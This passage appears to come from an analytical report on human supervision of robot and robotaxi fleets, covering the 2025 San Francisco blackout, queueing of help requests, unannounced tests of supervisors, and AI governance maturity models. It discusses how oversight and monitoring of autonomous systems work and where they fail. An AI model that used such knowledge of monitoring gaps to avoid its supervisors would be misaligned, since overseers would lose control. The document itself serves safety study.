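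People must also be able to stop work without a penalty. Interiano describes a policy at Aurora that bars retaliation against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. The warehouse should extend this protection to workers whose stops turn out to be unnecessary. The fleet can already handle hundreds of false alarms a day, so a few needless stops by workers would hardly matter. Reprimanding a worker for one might save a few minutes but make others hesitate to stop work when they should.

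### The San Francisco power cut

The Uber car had its own supervisor, but most fleets now share remote staff among many vehicles. This works as long as the vehicles don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the affected area.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. On the day of a power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems with the dark signals in the first hours of the outage, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service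 at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. Its statement that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled appears to confuse stops with vehicles. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

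According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff trying to move cars that were waiting for Waymo called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026. A member of the city's Board of Supervisors contrasted that wait with a legal requirement of 30 seconds.

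Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. For a single broken traffic light, a request takes a few seconds and may catch a mistake. In a blackout, however, hundreds of cars send requests about the same condition, and each answer helps only one car. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them.

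This should prevent the same problem from recurring, but others can arise in a city. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), thinks regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. That is reasonable, since an earthquake could cut the power, damage the roads and overload the phone network at the same time.

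### Fleet stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The stoppage trapped some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, Fortune, 2026). Police recorded no injuries, although Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars. China then suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026).

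If a fault prevents vehicles from moving, advice from a remote agent may be useless, and somebody has to go to each vehicle. Ten crews that took 15 minutes per car, including travel, would need two and a half hours to clear 100 cars. A fleet operator therefore has to plan for field staff as well as remote agents.

In November 2026, Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area after cars got stuck on flooded streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* records that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. At least two cars were still stranded, one of them blocking a flooded junction. Reducing the fleet was sensible because it left fewer cars on the road that could get stuck.

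### How many vehicles per person

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Roughly half of its agents work in the Philippines. The website Human Progress argues that the staffing figures show how rarely the cars need help. By contrast, it says, Chinese regulators long required about one remote person for every three vehicles before relaxing the rule.

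Waymo's figures partly support that argument. Seventy agents working around the clock would have about 706,000 minutes a week for 400,000 trips, so the average trip can receive at most about 1.8 minutes of human attention. People plainly aren't driving these cars remotely. But a weekly average is a poor guide to a blackout, when demand for help is concentrated in one city and one hour.

All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often remote staff intervene. Without that number, nobody outside a company can calculate whether it has enough staff for a day when machines need help unusually often. EU law sets no maximum number of machines per person.

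### When 200 robots call at once

Suppose the wireless network in the warehouse fails briefly, and 200 of the 1,000 robots stop and send help requests. Ten supervisors are on duty, and each request takes two minutes to handle. The requests need 200 × 2 = 400 minutes of work, so ten people take 40 minutes to clear the queue. Robots are stopped for about 21 minutes on average.

That assumes nobody else calls. If the rest of the fleet still makes 200 calls an hour, those calls keep 6.7 of the ten supervisors busy and leave 3.3 for the queue:

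time to clear = (waiting calls × minutes per call) / (supervisors − new calls per minute × minutes per call)

The queue now takes 400 / 3.3 = 120 minutes to clear. At 300 new calls an hour, it never clears, because new calls take up all ten supervisors' time. In a warehouse, stopped robots can raise the call rate towards that level by blocking other robots, which then call too.

Doubling the number of supervisors to 20 cuts the time to clear the queue from 120 minutes to 30, because all the additional people can work on the queue. Paying ten more people to wait for a rare emergency would be expensive, but the operator could train packers or technicians to answer simple calls. Aurora has trained some of its former vehicle operators as remote specialists. Zoox's letter mentions bringing in additional staff, transferring calls to another centre, and reducing the number of available robotaxis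 when its agents are busy. If the warehouse halved the calls from its working robots by giving some of them no new jobs, the original ten supervisors could clear the queue in an hour.

The operator can also stagger requests and change their order. A robot parked in a charging bay can wait to call until supervisors have helped one that is blocking a fire exit. If 20 of the 200 robots are obstructing something important, ten supervisors who answer those calls first can deal with them in four minutes. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing a jam may require moving vehicles in a particular order. A system that treats each call separately could have supervisors trying to free a robot whose way out is still blocked.

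The harm a queue does depends largely on where the robots wait. Aurora designs its trucks to pull off the road safely if nobody answers. A warehouse robot should complete its approved exit before it calls for help. If all 200 robots did this, they would lose about 70 robot-hours in the 40-minute queue, or 0.3% of a day's work. A robot that waits in front of a fire door could do far more harm.

The most effective remedy is to reduce the number of calls. Better software has done this for some problems. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, although the share would also fall if other calls increased. Supervisors can also answer many calls at once. If 180 of the 200 robots stopped because of the same network fault, one supervisor could spend five minutes confirming that the fault was over and release them together,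 while the other nine answered the remaining 20 calls. The queue would clear in about five minutes if no new calls came in. But one wrong answer would affect all 180 robots, so the supervisor should release five first and watch them.

Having robots call supervisors less often removes a human check, which matters if the check was catching mistakes. The operator can find out by counting how often supervisors reject a robot's proposals and by occasionally inserting a proposal they should reject. If supervisors approve 999 of every 1,000 real proposals and most of the planted bad ones, the calls add delay and very little safety.

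### Does a human supervisor add protection?

Ono treats the frontline worker's right to override a machine as essential, and for some decisions it clearly is. After an earthquake, software might keep a fleet running because every robot is still within its limits, while a person can judge that the building may be unsafe and stop them all. In San Francisco, people decided to suspend the service, and firefighters and police moved at least two cars by hand. They had minutes to act and could see things the cars could not.

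The evidence that continuous watching works is much weaker. After reviewing research on aviation, air traffic control and other fields, the NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. They get worse as the automation improves, because they have little reason to keep watching a system that almost never fails. The board nevertheless named the supervisor's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause of the Uber crash. Visual Expert, a human-factors consultancy, finds this highly surprising given what the board accepts about human attention.

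The criticism is partly right, because the supervisor broke a clear rule and an attentive person would probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe. But Uber employed 254 such supervisors in Tempe and knew that some of them used their phones. A company that relies on hundreds of people to watch a road for hours should expect some of them to be looking away when a hazard appears.

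The crash also shows how relying on a supervisor can make a system less safe. Uber held back its own brakes partly to give a person time to take over, and the car had no automatic emergency braking as a backup. If Uber's engineers had assumed that nobody was watching, they would have had a much stronger reason to keep Volvo's emergency braking working. An operator should calculate the risk from its robots as if nobody were supervising them, and count on human help only for hazards where tests show that people respond in time.

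Tests of human supervision need to be unannounced. During a normal shift, a warehouse could make one robot report a leaking box, have another stop across a fire route, and let a third carry a harmless package to the wrong aisle without alerting anyone. The safety manager would record how long it took someone to deal with each problem. If nobody noticed the third robot for 20 minutes, the operator should assume that a real mistake of the same kind would last at least as long.

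## How AI governance maturity models score policy and operation

An unannounced drill tests one warehouse on one shift. A customer, insurer or regulator may also want to know whether the company runs all its sites this way, and whether it would still do so if the safety manager left. People use maturity models to answer such questions. These are scales, usually with four or five levels, that describe how developed an organisation's practices are. Most AI maturity models cover companies or software agents, and only a few cover robots.

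### Where the levels come from

In November 1986, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on a way for the US government to assess its software contractors. The institute released a questionnaire in 1987 and a full model in 1991, which Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, revised. It has five levels:

1. **Initial.** People improvise, and success depends on individuals.
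2. **Repeatable.** Projects have enough basic management to repeat earlier successes.
3. **Defined.** The whole organisation follows a documented process.
4. **Managed.** Managers measure the process and the product.
5. **Optimizing.** The organisation uses those measurements to keep improving.

A maturity level rates an organisation's ability to repeat its results. Paulk and colleagues accept that an immature organisation can do excellent work through the "heroic efforts of a dedicated team", but it may not be able to repeat that work without the same people. For example, a warehouse might have a good safety record because one technician can hear when a robot's brakes are wearing out. Its maturity would still be low, because the record could end when that technician retires.

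The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 should also meet all the level 2 requirements. They are only a ranking, so the step from level 1 to level 2 need not be as large as the step from level 4 to level 5, or reduce risk by the same amount.

Paulk and colleagues complain that people too often treated the 1987 questionnaire as the model itself, when the institute had meant it as a simple way to find weaknesses. Many AI maturity models are little more than questionnaires, so the same mistake is easy to make with them.

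### Apart, blended or on one ladder

Current models differ in how far they separate policy from operation. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) separates them most clearly, giving each company one score for its organisational processes and another for the measures it applies to its AI systems. *Automated Governance Maturity Model* (Flannery, Ignácio and colleagues), a checklist for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source software body, scores policy, evaluation, enforcement and audit separately, then combines the scores into an overall grade. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) covers 12 areas of governance but compares companies by a single level.

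Other models put runtime enforcement higher on a single scale. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026), which presents a model for hospitals, places access control and logging at level 2 of four and policy control at level 3. *The Moral Check* (2026) assigns a low level, "Cosmetic Compliance", to companies that publish ethical principles without any runtime enforcement, and rejects them for production use. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a reference design for controlling a company's AI systems, includes self-assessment questions with a separate short scale for each topic.

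| Model | Treatment of policy and operation | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | Apart | Two levels out of five |
| Flannery and colleagues | Apart, then blended | Four percentages and a grade from A to F |
| Acharya | Blended | One level out of five |
| Prakash and colleagues | One ladder | One level out of four |
| *The Moral Check* | One ladder | A score and a verdict on production use |
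| Sure | A ladder for each topic | Seven scores from 0 to 3 |

A single ladder of maturity levels suits a company that writes its rules first and automates them later. It doesn't fit a warehouse with excellent scanners and well-tested brakes where nobody knows who chose the 1.4-metre limit or who may change it. Separate scores for policy and operation would accurately describe that warehouse as strong in operation and weak in policy.

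A ladder can also wrongly imply that every rule should end up in software. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) lists features that make a rule suitable for runtime enforcement: the harm must be prevented before the action, a machine can observe the relevant facts, the rule is precise, and applying it takes little social or ethical judgement. The 1.4-metre limit has all of these features, but a rule that managers must consult packers before redesigning their aisles has almost none and should stay in the policy layer permanently.

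A fair runtime score should therefore count only rules suited to software enforcement. Suppose software enforces the 12 of the warehouse's 40 rules that have tests, and only 25 of the 40 are suited to software. Coverage is then 48% of the suitable rules, compared with 30% of all rules. A company could inflate its score by declaring awkward rules unsuitable, so an assessor should read the list of exclusions.

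### The 2024 survey

Reuel and colleagues surveyed 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. The respondents were senior executives at companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more, and each had some knowledge of how their company made decisions about "responsible AI" (practices that limit AI's harms).

The organisational questions covered matters such as governance structure, risk management, purchasing, training and support from the chief executive. For operational maturity, executives first chose the risks relevant to their company, then reported how far it had implemented specific measures against them, such as bias tests, protection against attacks, and failover plans. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and use the same five bands:

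| Level | Score | Organisational meaning | Operational meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0–12.5 | Little awareness and no plans | No action on identified risks |
| Assessing | 12.5–37.5 | Aware of the need and considering options | Few or no formal measures |
| Determined | 37.5–62.5 | Foundations of governance in place | A few measures fully in place, most ad hoc or in early roll-out |
| Managed | 62.5–87.5 | Comprehensive measures, with company-wide adoption under way | A wide range of measures fully in place |
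| Optimized | 87.5–100 | An established approach that looks ahead | Comprehensive measures that the company keeps adapting |

On the organisational scale, 9% of companies reached the top level, and the most common level was "Managed". On the operational scale, only 0.8% reached the top level and 7% scored zero. The average operational score was about 35, which counts as "Assessing". No company reached the top level on both scales. The weakest operational area was human interaction, which includes teaching users a system's limits and watching for misuse.

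Reuel and colleagues conclude that formal structures exist but implementation lags, and that companies may look better prepared than they are. This is plausible and fits the earlier example of a written procedure that allows the night-shift lead to take an action the software blocks. But the two scores are calculated using different rules, which could produce a gap by themselves.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

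Each organisational answer earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, depending on how advanced it is. An operational measure earns 100 if the company has fully implemented it and 0 otherwise:

organisational score = average of the graded answers

operational score = 100 × measures fully in place / relevant measures

A company that gives the 75-point answer to all eight organisational questions scores 75, which is "Managed". If four of its twelve relevant operational measures are fully in place and the other eight are being rolled out to every system that needs them, it scores 4 / 12, or 33%, on operations. That is "Assessing", two levels lower.

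The operational questions also had five answers, from "not applied" to "fully operationalized", with "rolling out" fourth. If Reuel and colleagues had graded them like the organisational ones, each of the eight unfinished measures would have earned 75 points. The company would then score (4 × 100 + 8 × 75) / 12 = 83 and be "Managed" on both scales. The survey's description of "Determined", a few measures in place and most in early roll-out, also fits this company better than that of the level it receives.

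Unfinished work gets very different credit on the two sides. A company still rolling out its risk-management framework meets the description of the fourth organisational level, worth 75 points, while one still rolling out its defences against attacks gets no points for them. The organisational scale is stricter in another respect, because a fully operational monitoring system earns only 75 points. To earn the last 25, the company must continuously look for new risks.

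Comparing 9% with 0.8% therefore doesn't show that companies are eleven times better at policy than at practice. The average operational score is more informative because it is the share of relevant measures that are fully in place. Executives at large companies reported that their companies had completed about a third of the measures they considered relevant. That is a poor result whatever the levels are called, and executives have reasons to overstate their companies' progress. Reuel and colleagues warn about this bias and that their sample may not represent companies in general.

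The survey's operational measures include logging and failover plans, but also carbon statements and checks on training data and documentation, which don't govern a system while it runs. Monitoring a system after its release, one of the central runtime tasks, counts towards the organisational score. A warehouse operator could therefore do well on the operational scale by auditing its data and measuring its energy use, without having a reliable way to stop a robot. The survey is good evidence that companies leave many technical measures unfinished, but it didn't measure runtime governance separately.

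### Newer surveys

These answers are almost three years old, and companies have since done more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The report also covers a McKinsey maturity survey with four levels. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the levels range from having developed basic practices to having comprehensive practices fully in operation, and the average is now 2.3, up from 2.0.

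An average maturity level is hard to interpret. An average of 2.3 could mean that 70% of companies are at level 2 and 30% at level 3, or that about 57% are at level 1 and 43% at level 4. State of AI's *AI Governance Has a Maturity Problem* more usefully reports that about a third of the roughly 500 organisations reached level 3 or higher in areas including strategy, governance and controls on AI agents.

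*Context Engineering* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries. Only 21% of companies had a mature model for governing AI agents, while about 75% planned to deploy agents within two years. Policies have clearly spread, but none of these surveys repeats the separate scores from 2024, so they don't show whether the gap between policy and operation has narrowed.

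### Results from simulations

Surveys describe companies' maturity but don't establish that a higher level prevents harm. Acharya tested whether it does for the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, published in March 2026, in 750 simulation runs across five business scenarios and five levels. Simulated companies at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at level 1, and 94.3% less "sprawl", meaning duplicate, forgotten or unauthorised agents.

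No real company took part in these runs. The results of such a simulation depend largely on its assumptions about how governance changes risk. If a modeller gives each agent a 5% monthly chance of an incident at level 1 and a 0.2% chance at level 5, the simulation will produce about 96% fewer incidents at level 5 than at level 1. The differences between Acharya's levels were also statistically significant, but this adds little evidence because enough runs will make any built-in difference significant.

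Prakash and colleagues state that they assumed all their event probabilities, detection rates and adoption curves. In their simulation, hospitals using their framework had 56 to 63% fewer incidents than hospitals with no governance. But the hospitals using the framework reached level 2 in only about a fifth of runs, and no other hospitals reached it. About 80% of the benefit disappeared when adoption stalled, which is a useful warning for anyone planning such a programme, though this result also depends on the assumptions.

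A real test would follow companies as they moved up the maturity levels. A warehouse operator with 20 sites could improve governance at ten randomly chosen sites first, then compare the two groups of sites on near misses per 1,000 human-robot encounters.

### Questions and checklists

Sure's questions cover seven topics, including policy, control of agents, and observability. On policy, Sure asks whether a machine can enforce the rules at runtime. Documents and training material are weak evidence of this, while decisions to allow, deny, modify or escalate an action as it happens are strong evidence. A company scores 0 if a control isn't visible, 1 if it is documented but manual, 2 if it exists in selected systems, and 3 if the whole enterprise can reuse it.

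These points mostly measure how widely a company has installed a control. A warehouse with 1,000 robots would score 2 whether it had approval gates on 200 of them or 990. If it installed a gate with a half-metre separation limit on every robot, it could score 3 even though that distance is too short to keep people safe. Sure describes the questions as a lightweight assessment and leaves a full maturity model for future work.

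The CNCF checklist is more detailed, with 65 practices. CNCF says a team can assess each one independently, for a single product or the whole organisation. Evaluation means checking whether systems follow the policies, enforcement means acting on the result, and audit means keeping evidence that others can examine. Every practice has the same weight, and a company that ticks at least 80% of them gets an A.

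Because only 11 of the 65 practices concern enforcement, the overall grade can be badly misleading:

| Category | Practices | Company A ticks | Company B ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Audit | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Overall | 65 | 54 (83%, grade A) | 11 (17%, grade F) |

Company A would detect every violation and record it well but do nothing to stop it. Flannery and colleagues do advise companies to look for their weakest category, where Company A's zero would be obvious. An operator who uses the checklist should report the four percentages and leave out the overall grade.

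This maturity model was written for cloud software, and some of its standards allow far too much time between checks for robots. One practice is to evaluate running services at least daily, which could let a robot violate its separation limit all day. Other practices transfer well, such as making exceptions to a rule expire automatically, basing responses on the severity of the violation, and preventing anyone from altering the enforcement log.

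### The objection from the CASE paper

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue that existing maturity models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely companies have adopted them, but not whether those activities suit the way a system fails.

They divide the problem into four layers, each with its own established discipline: control theory for a single agent, complex adaptive systems theory for groups of agents, cybernetics for human supervision, and reliability engineering for whole fleets. In the warehouse, better braking helps one robot avoid a packer but does little when 200 robots block each other. A company could have a documented, widely adopted and regularly reviewed braking programme and still have no way to deal with the jam.

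For supervision, they propose a condition that a company could fail even with perfect paperwork:

human capacity × gain from tools ≥ demand from the machines, at its peak

They define capacity and demand in terms of the variety of behaviour, which they admit is hard to measure. The number of calls for help is a crude substitute. The ten supervisors in the warehouse can handle 300 two-minute calls an hour. If a fault produces 600, the software has to resolve or combine half of them, which is a gain of 2. Under most checklists, the company would get credit for having an escalation procedure, whatever the gain.

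Telukunta and colleagues also want a score in which strength in one layer can't make up for the absence of another:

score = 0.6 × weakest layer + 0.4 × average of all layers

Each layer gets a score between 0 and 1. If we apply this formula to Company A's four CNCF categories, which average 0.75, the company scores only 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. That is just above the 0.25 needed to leave the lowest level on the CASE scale.

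To support the framework, they classified 62 documented failures of AI agents and found that 82% involved more than one layer. They then scored 35 company deployments from public information. All 35 were at the lowest level, because none had published evidence of governing the interactions between agents. Two of their predictions were wrong. They expected many failures to originate mainly in groups of agents or in human supervision, but only 15% did. They also expected supervision to be the weakest layer, and it was not.

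The objection is sound, but their model only partly meets it. They score each layer by how many of their listed mechanisms a company can show evidence for. This again counts things that exist, and it relies on the list containing mechanisms that suit the failures. Scoring from public information also treats anything a company hasn't published as missing. All 35 deployments scored at the lowest level, so the study can't show that a better score means fewer failures. Its failure data also excludes physical robots.

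### Why an operator might still use one

Paulk and colleagues already required a mature organisation's processes to be "fit for use" and consistent with how people actually work. The CASE objection therefore applies mainly to models that kept the levels but dropped this condition. An assessor can restore the condition by asking which failure each practice should prevent and whether it would do so in time.

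Even a plain checklist can reveal what is missing, and a blank is much stronger evidence of a problem than a tick is of good governance. For example, if nobody on the night shift has the authority to stop the fleet, the warehouse has a serious problem under any theory of governance.

Counting injuries is also a slow way to compare sites. Suppose one warehouse has a serious injury every five years on average, and another has them twice as often. In any given year, the safer site has an 82% chance of having no serious injuries, and the more dangerous site has a 67% chance. One year without a serious injury is therefore weak evidence of which site is safer, but an assessor could find out within a week that one of them never tests its robots' brakes.

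Assessors need to examine the system itself, or at least its test records. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a maturity model for individual releases of software agents, includes this in its scoring. It rates each of 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and separately grades the evidence, from documentation up to independent testing. An agent can reach the first two of seven levels on documents and code, but it must demonstrate safe behaviour in actual runs to reach the higher levels.

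Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agents using only code and documentation. Seventeen reached level 1, one reached level 2, and the other 12 were undecided because the language models judging them did not have the necessary files. When the models assessed the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same. When the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 results stayed the same. They found no other AI maturity or governance model that reported how consistently assessors assign its levels, so a company's level may depend partly on which documents it hands over.

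Robot operators should copy the separate grade for evidence. A warehouse could rate the design of its stop procedure 3 and note that the only evidence is the manual, so the assessor would know to ask for a timed stop. Operators should not copy all of the scoring, because an emergency stop has to be compulsory for a robot. In the version Naik and colleagues tested, an emergency stop counts only if it raises an agent's score, so an agent without one loses no points.

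## Maturity models for robots and other physical systems

A maturity level for robots may describe what the machine can do, how ready a company is to use it, or how well the company protects the people around it. A supplier who advertises "level 4" could mean any of these, so an operator has to find out what each scale measures before comparing levels.

### Ability and readiness

The consulting firm BCG published a scale of robot ability in 2026. Level 1 is conventional automation, in which robots repeat programmed movements. At level 2, a robot can see where a part is and which way it is facing. Level 3 adds dexterous handling of soft or tightly packed items, level 4 adds planning the steps to reach a goal, and level 5 adds reasoning about what an action will cause. BCG's example of level 3 is Amazon's picking robot Vulcan. Amazon reports that Vulcan can handle about 75% of more than a million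 different items.

BCG designed the levels to help companies decide when to invest. A high level doesn't indicate good governance, and it usually makes governance harder, because a level 4 robot makes its own plans and something has to check them. Robots also don't always reach the levels in order. Grok 4.7, the unsteady model in the robot-arm tests by Zhu and colleagues, seems further along at level 4 than at level 3.

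The maturity model in Deloitte's *Physical AI: The moment of acceleration* (2026) covers both what the technology can do and how ready a company is for it. The four technology stages are automation, "collaborative digitalisation" (robots with sensors share space with people and report data), a digital twin (a live virtual copy of the operation), and physical AI (machines perceive, decide and act for themselves). Deloitte says a company should also standardise its processes, cut waste and retrain its staff, and it describes what each of these looks like at every stage. Standardisation, for example, starts with people following written procedures and ends with equipment that configures itself.

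Deloitte calls governance an "emerging dimension" and defines no stages for it. The paper recognises that risks can arise too fast for people to intervene directly. But the responses it describes are mainly corporate rules about data, explainability, accountability and when not to use AI, none of which would stop a robot in time. The description of stage 4 doesn't require anyone to measure how long a robot takes to stop. Deloitte is also unclear about who would stop it. In the text, people supervise and handle exceptions at stage 4, but the roadmap's goal is a factory with no human involvement.

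Deloitte and BCG both sell advice on automation, and Deloitte's paper lists the leader of its physical AI centre as a contact. BCG warns against investing too early, so neither publication is simply an advertisement. But more advanced automation always rates higher on both scales. A company that deliberately kept a simple, predictable robot for a dangerous job would be rated lower, even though that may be the safer choice.

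### The Physical AI Safety Maturity Model

*Physical AI Safety Maturity Model (PAS-MM)* (2026), a preprint by the independent researcher Mati Melchior, rates a company's safety practice on five levels: ad-hoc, documented, compliant, certified, and defence-in-depth. The company answers 30 questions about hazard analysis, software safety, hardware safety, certification, operational monitoring, and incident response, and a rubric converts its score, from 0 to 90, into a level. Two of the six categories, monitoring and incident response, concern machines already in use.

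Melchior ties the levels to two functional-safety standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, which grade a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. This gives the model a firmer basis than a questionnaire alone, but each grade applies to only one function on one machine. At performance level d of ISO 13849, a common requirement for industrial robots, a function may fail dangerously once every one million to ten million hours. The warehouse's 1,000 robots together run for about 8.8 million hours a year. If the function that stops a robot for a person met that level on every robot, the fleet would have roughly one to nine dangerous failures a year. Each would hurt somebody only if a person stepped in front of the robot before anyone noticed the fault, so certified robots still need considerable monitoring.

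Melchior also rated about 30 organisations from public information. Most were at levels 1 and 2, a few were at 3 and 4, and none reached 5. These are one researcher's untested ratings. As with the CASE scores, a company that publishes little may look worse than it is.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, show how little an outsider can establish this way. They broke the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 audit questions and tried to answer them for Cruise from the public record of the 2023 crash. Even with several official investigations, they could answer only 51. They marked the other 108 "not assessed" and left them out of the maturity averages. On 50 of the 51 questions they answered, Cruise failed to meet the standard, which is unsurprising because crash reports seldom describe what a company did well.

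The maturity ratings are hard to check. A companion survey, *Mapping the Physical AI Safety Gap* (2026), covers 155 organisations, 123 of them Israeli, but does not include individual companies' classifications, which are reserved for later editions. Another companion paper, *Towards a Physical AI Safety Certification Framework* (2026), already uses a maturity assessment of the industry as one of three arguments for new certification criteria. The case for those criteria may be good, but the ratings add little to it until others can reproduce them.

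### Adding scores or taking the weakest

The model's published summary mentions no minimum score for any category. If the six categories have equal weight, each is worth 15 points. Without minimums, an operator could score 60 out of 90 with full marks in four categories and zero in the other two, operational monitoring and incident response. It would have analysed its hazards and certified its hardware, but it might not notice a failed scanner and would have no plan for responding to a resulting injury. Another operator with 10 points in every category would also score 60. An insurer or customer who wants to use the model should check the full rubric for minimums before looking at an operator's total.

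The certification paper itself suggests that such gaps matter. One of its four proposed criteria is monitoring the AI's behaviour as conditions change, and another is having an audit trail and a way to respond to incidents. The operator with two empty categories would presumably fail both criteria.

The other two criteria concern backup protection: a separate hardware safety mechanism, and an analysis of failures that could disable two channels at once. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail once in a million demands. But if 5% of each channel's failures have a shared cause, such as one dirty window in front of both sensors, both fail about once in 20,000 demands. A company that assumed independence could therefore get full marks for having two channels and still have about 50 times the risk it calculated.

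Rating a company by its weakest category would separate the two operators, with 0 for the first and 10 for the second. But an operator that scored 3 in one category and 5 in the rest would still be rated 3 after raising all the fives to 14. The method also magnifies assessors' mistakes. Suppose an operator deserves 10 in all six categories, and the assessor's scores are typically off by 1.5 points. The average of the six scores will usually be within about 0.6 of the right answer, whereas the lowest will be about 8.1 on average. With more categories, the lowest score of a company that is equally good at everything will tend to be even further below the score it deserves.

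Adding up scores from different areas makes sense only if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Brakes and sensors are partly interchangeable, because a robot that stops faster can detect people slightly later and still stop in time. But good brakes don't help when a robot has parked in front of a fire door and nobody is there to move it.

Ando proposes combining the two methods. Safety, security, governance, updates and awareness of the site's limits are gates, each with a minimum. Missing any minimum caps or blocks the overall rating, however well the robot does its job. The remaining dimensions contribute to a weighted score. A dimension becomes a gate if failure there could rule out deployment by itself, for example through unacceptable harm or an unapproved change to the model. High costs are not a gate because they make a robot less worthwhile but not illegitimate.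 Ando sets no universal thresholds, and nobody has yet validated the method on a large scale. Ando also lets other strengths offset a low score for human intervention, but for a fleet that depends on supervisors, the ability to reach one in time should be a gate.

Averaging scores can easily undermine a minimum requirement set elsewhere in a maturity model. Surve and colleagues score each practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, including monitoring, improvement and coordination between parts of the system. They sensibly require enough monitoring for a practice to reach the fourth maturity level. But they also report a separate assurance category based on the average of those three dimensions, and call it "High" from 2.5 upwards. A practice that scores 0 for monitoring and 4 for each of the other two averages 2.67, so it would count as high assurance despite having no monitoring.

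### Documented or working

Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years, because an airline can have an impressive safety manual that nobody opens. SM ICG's *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019), written by a group of national and regional regulators, asks four things about every process. Applied to near-miss reports in the warehouse, they might mean:

| Rating | Meaning in aviation | Near-miss reports in the warehouse |
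|---|---|---|
| Present | The company has documented it | The handbook explains how to report |
| Suitable | It fits the company's size, complexity and risks | Temporary staff can report from the aisle, in their own language |
| Operating | People use it and it produces something | Reports arrive, and those who sent them hear what happened next |
| Effective | It achieves its purpose and improves safety | The blind corner in aisle 14 gets a mirror, and near misses there fall |

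An assessor can usually establish "Present" from documents, but "Operating" may require records and conversations with staff. "Suitable" partly answers the complaint by Telukunta and colleagues that maturity models ignore whether an activity fits the way a system fails. SM ICG also tells assessors to check that safety indicators cover what is important, not just what is easy to measure, and to look closely at protections that rely only on a person stepping in. Both checks would be useful in a warehouse that tracks parcel counts more carefully than near misses.

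SM ICG advises against turning the ratings into a score, partly because scoring can encourage the wrong behaviour. Regulators can still set minimum ratings. Under EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017), the European regulator's version, an authority may lengthen the interval between audits only if every process is at least Operating and four are Effective: identifying hazards, assessing and reducing risks, managing changes, and monitoring compliance. A strong rating for training therefore cannot make up for a weak one for managing changes. The company must also have no findings of the most serious kind and have made its corrections on time.

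The number of organisations reaching each rating can fall quickly after the paperwork stage. *Status update on SMS implementation* (Bosso, Grama and Boersma, 2024) reported on 337 aircraft design organisations that had until March 2025 to introduce a safety management system. Every element was Present in 49 of them, Suitable in 15, Operating in four and Effective in one. About 12 times as many organisations therefore had the whole system on paper (Present) as had it working (Operating). Some drop is expected because each rating builds on the one before. The figures also predate the deadline, and about a third of the organisations had no rating.

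Two of the aviation rules need changing for robots. The first is that inspectors issue a formal finding when a process isn't Operating, but not when it is Operating without being Effective. That is reasonable for a training programme, whose benefits may take years to show, but too lenient for a stop button that takes six seconds to stop a robot. The second is that an undocumented process cannot count as Operating, because nobody can rely on it to happen consistently. A brake can work without being documented, so the warehouse needs separate ratings for the document and the machine.

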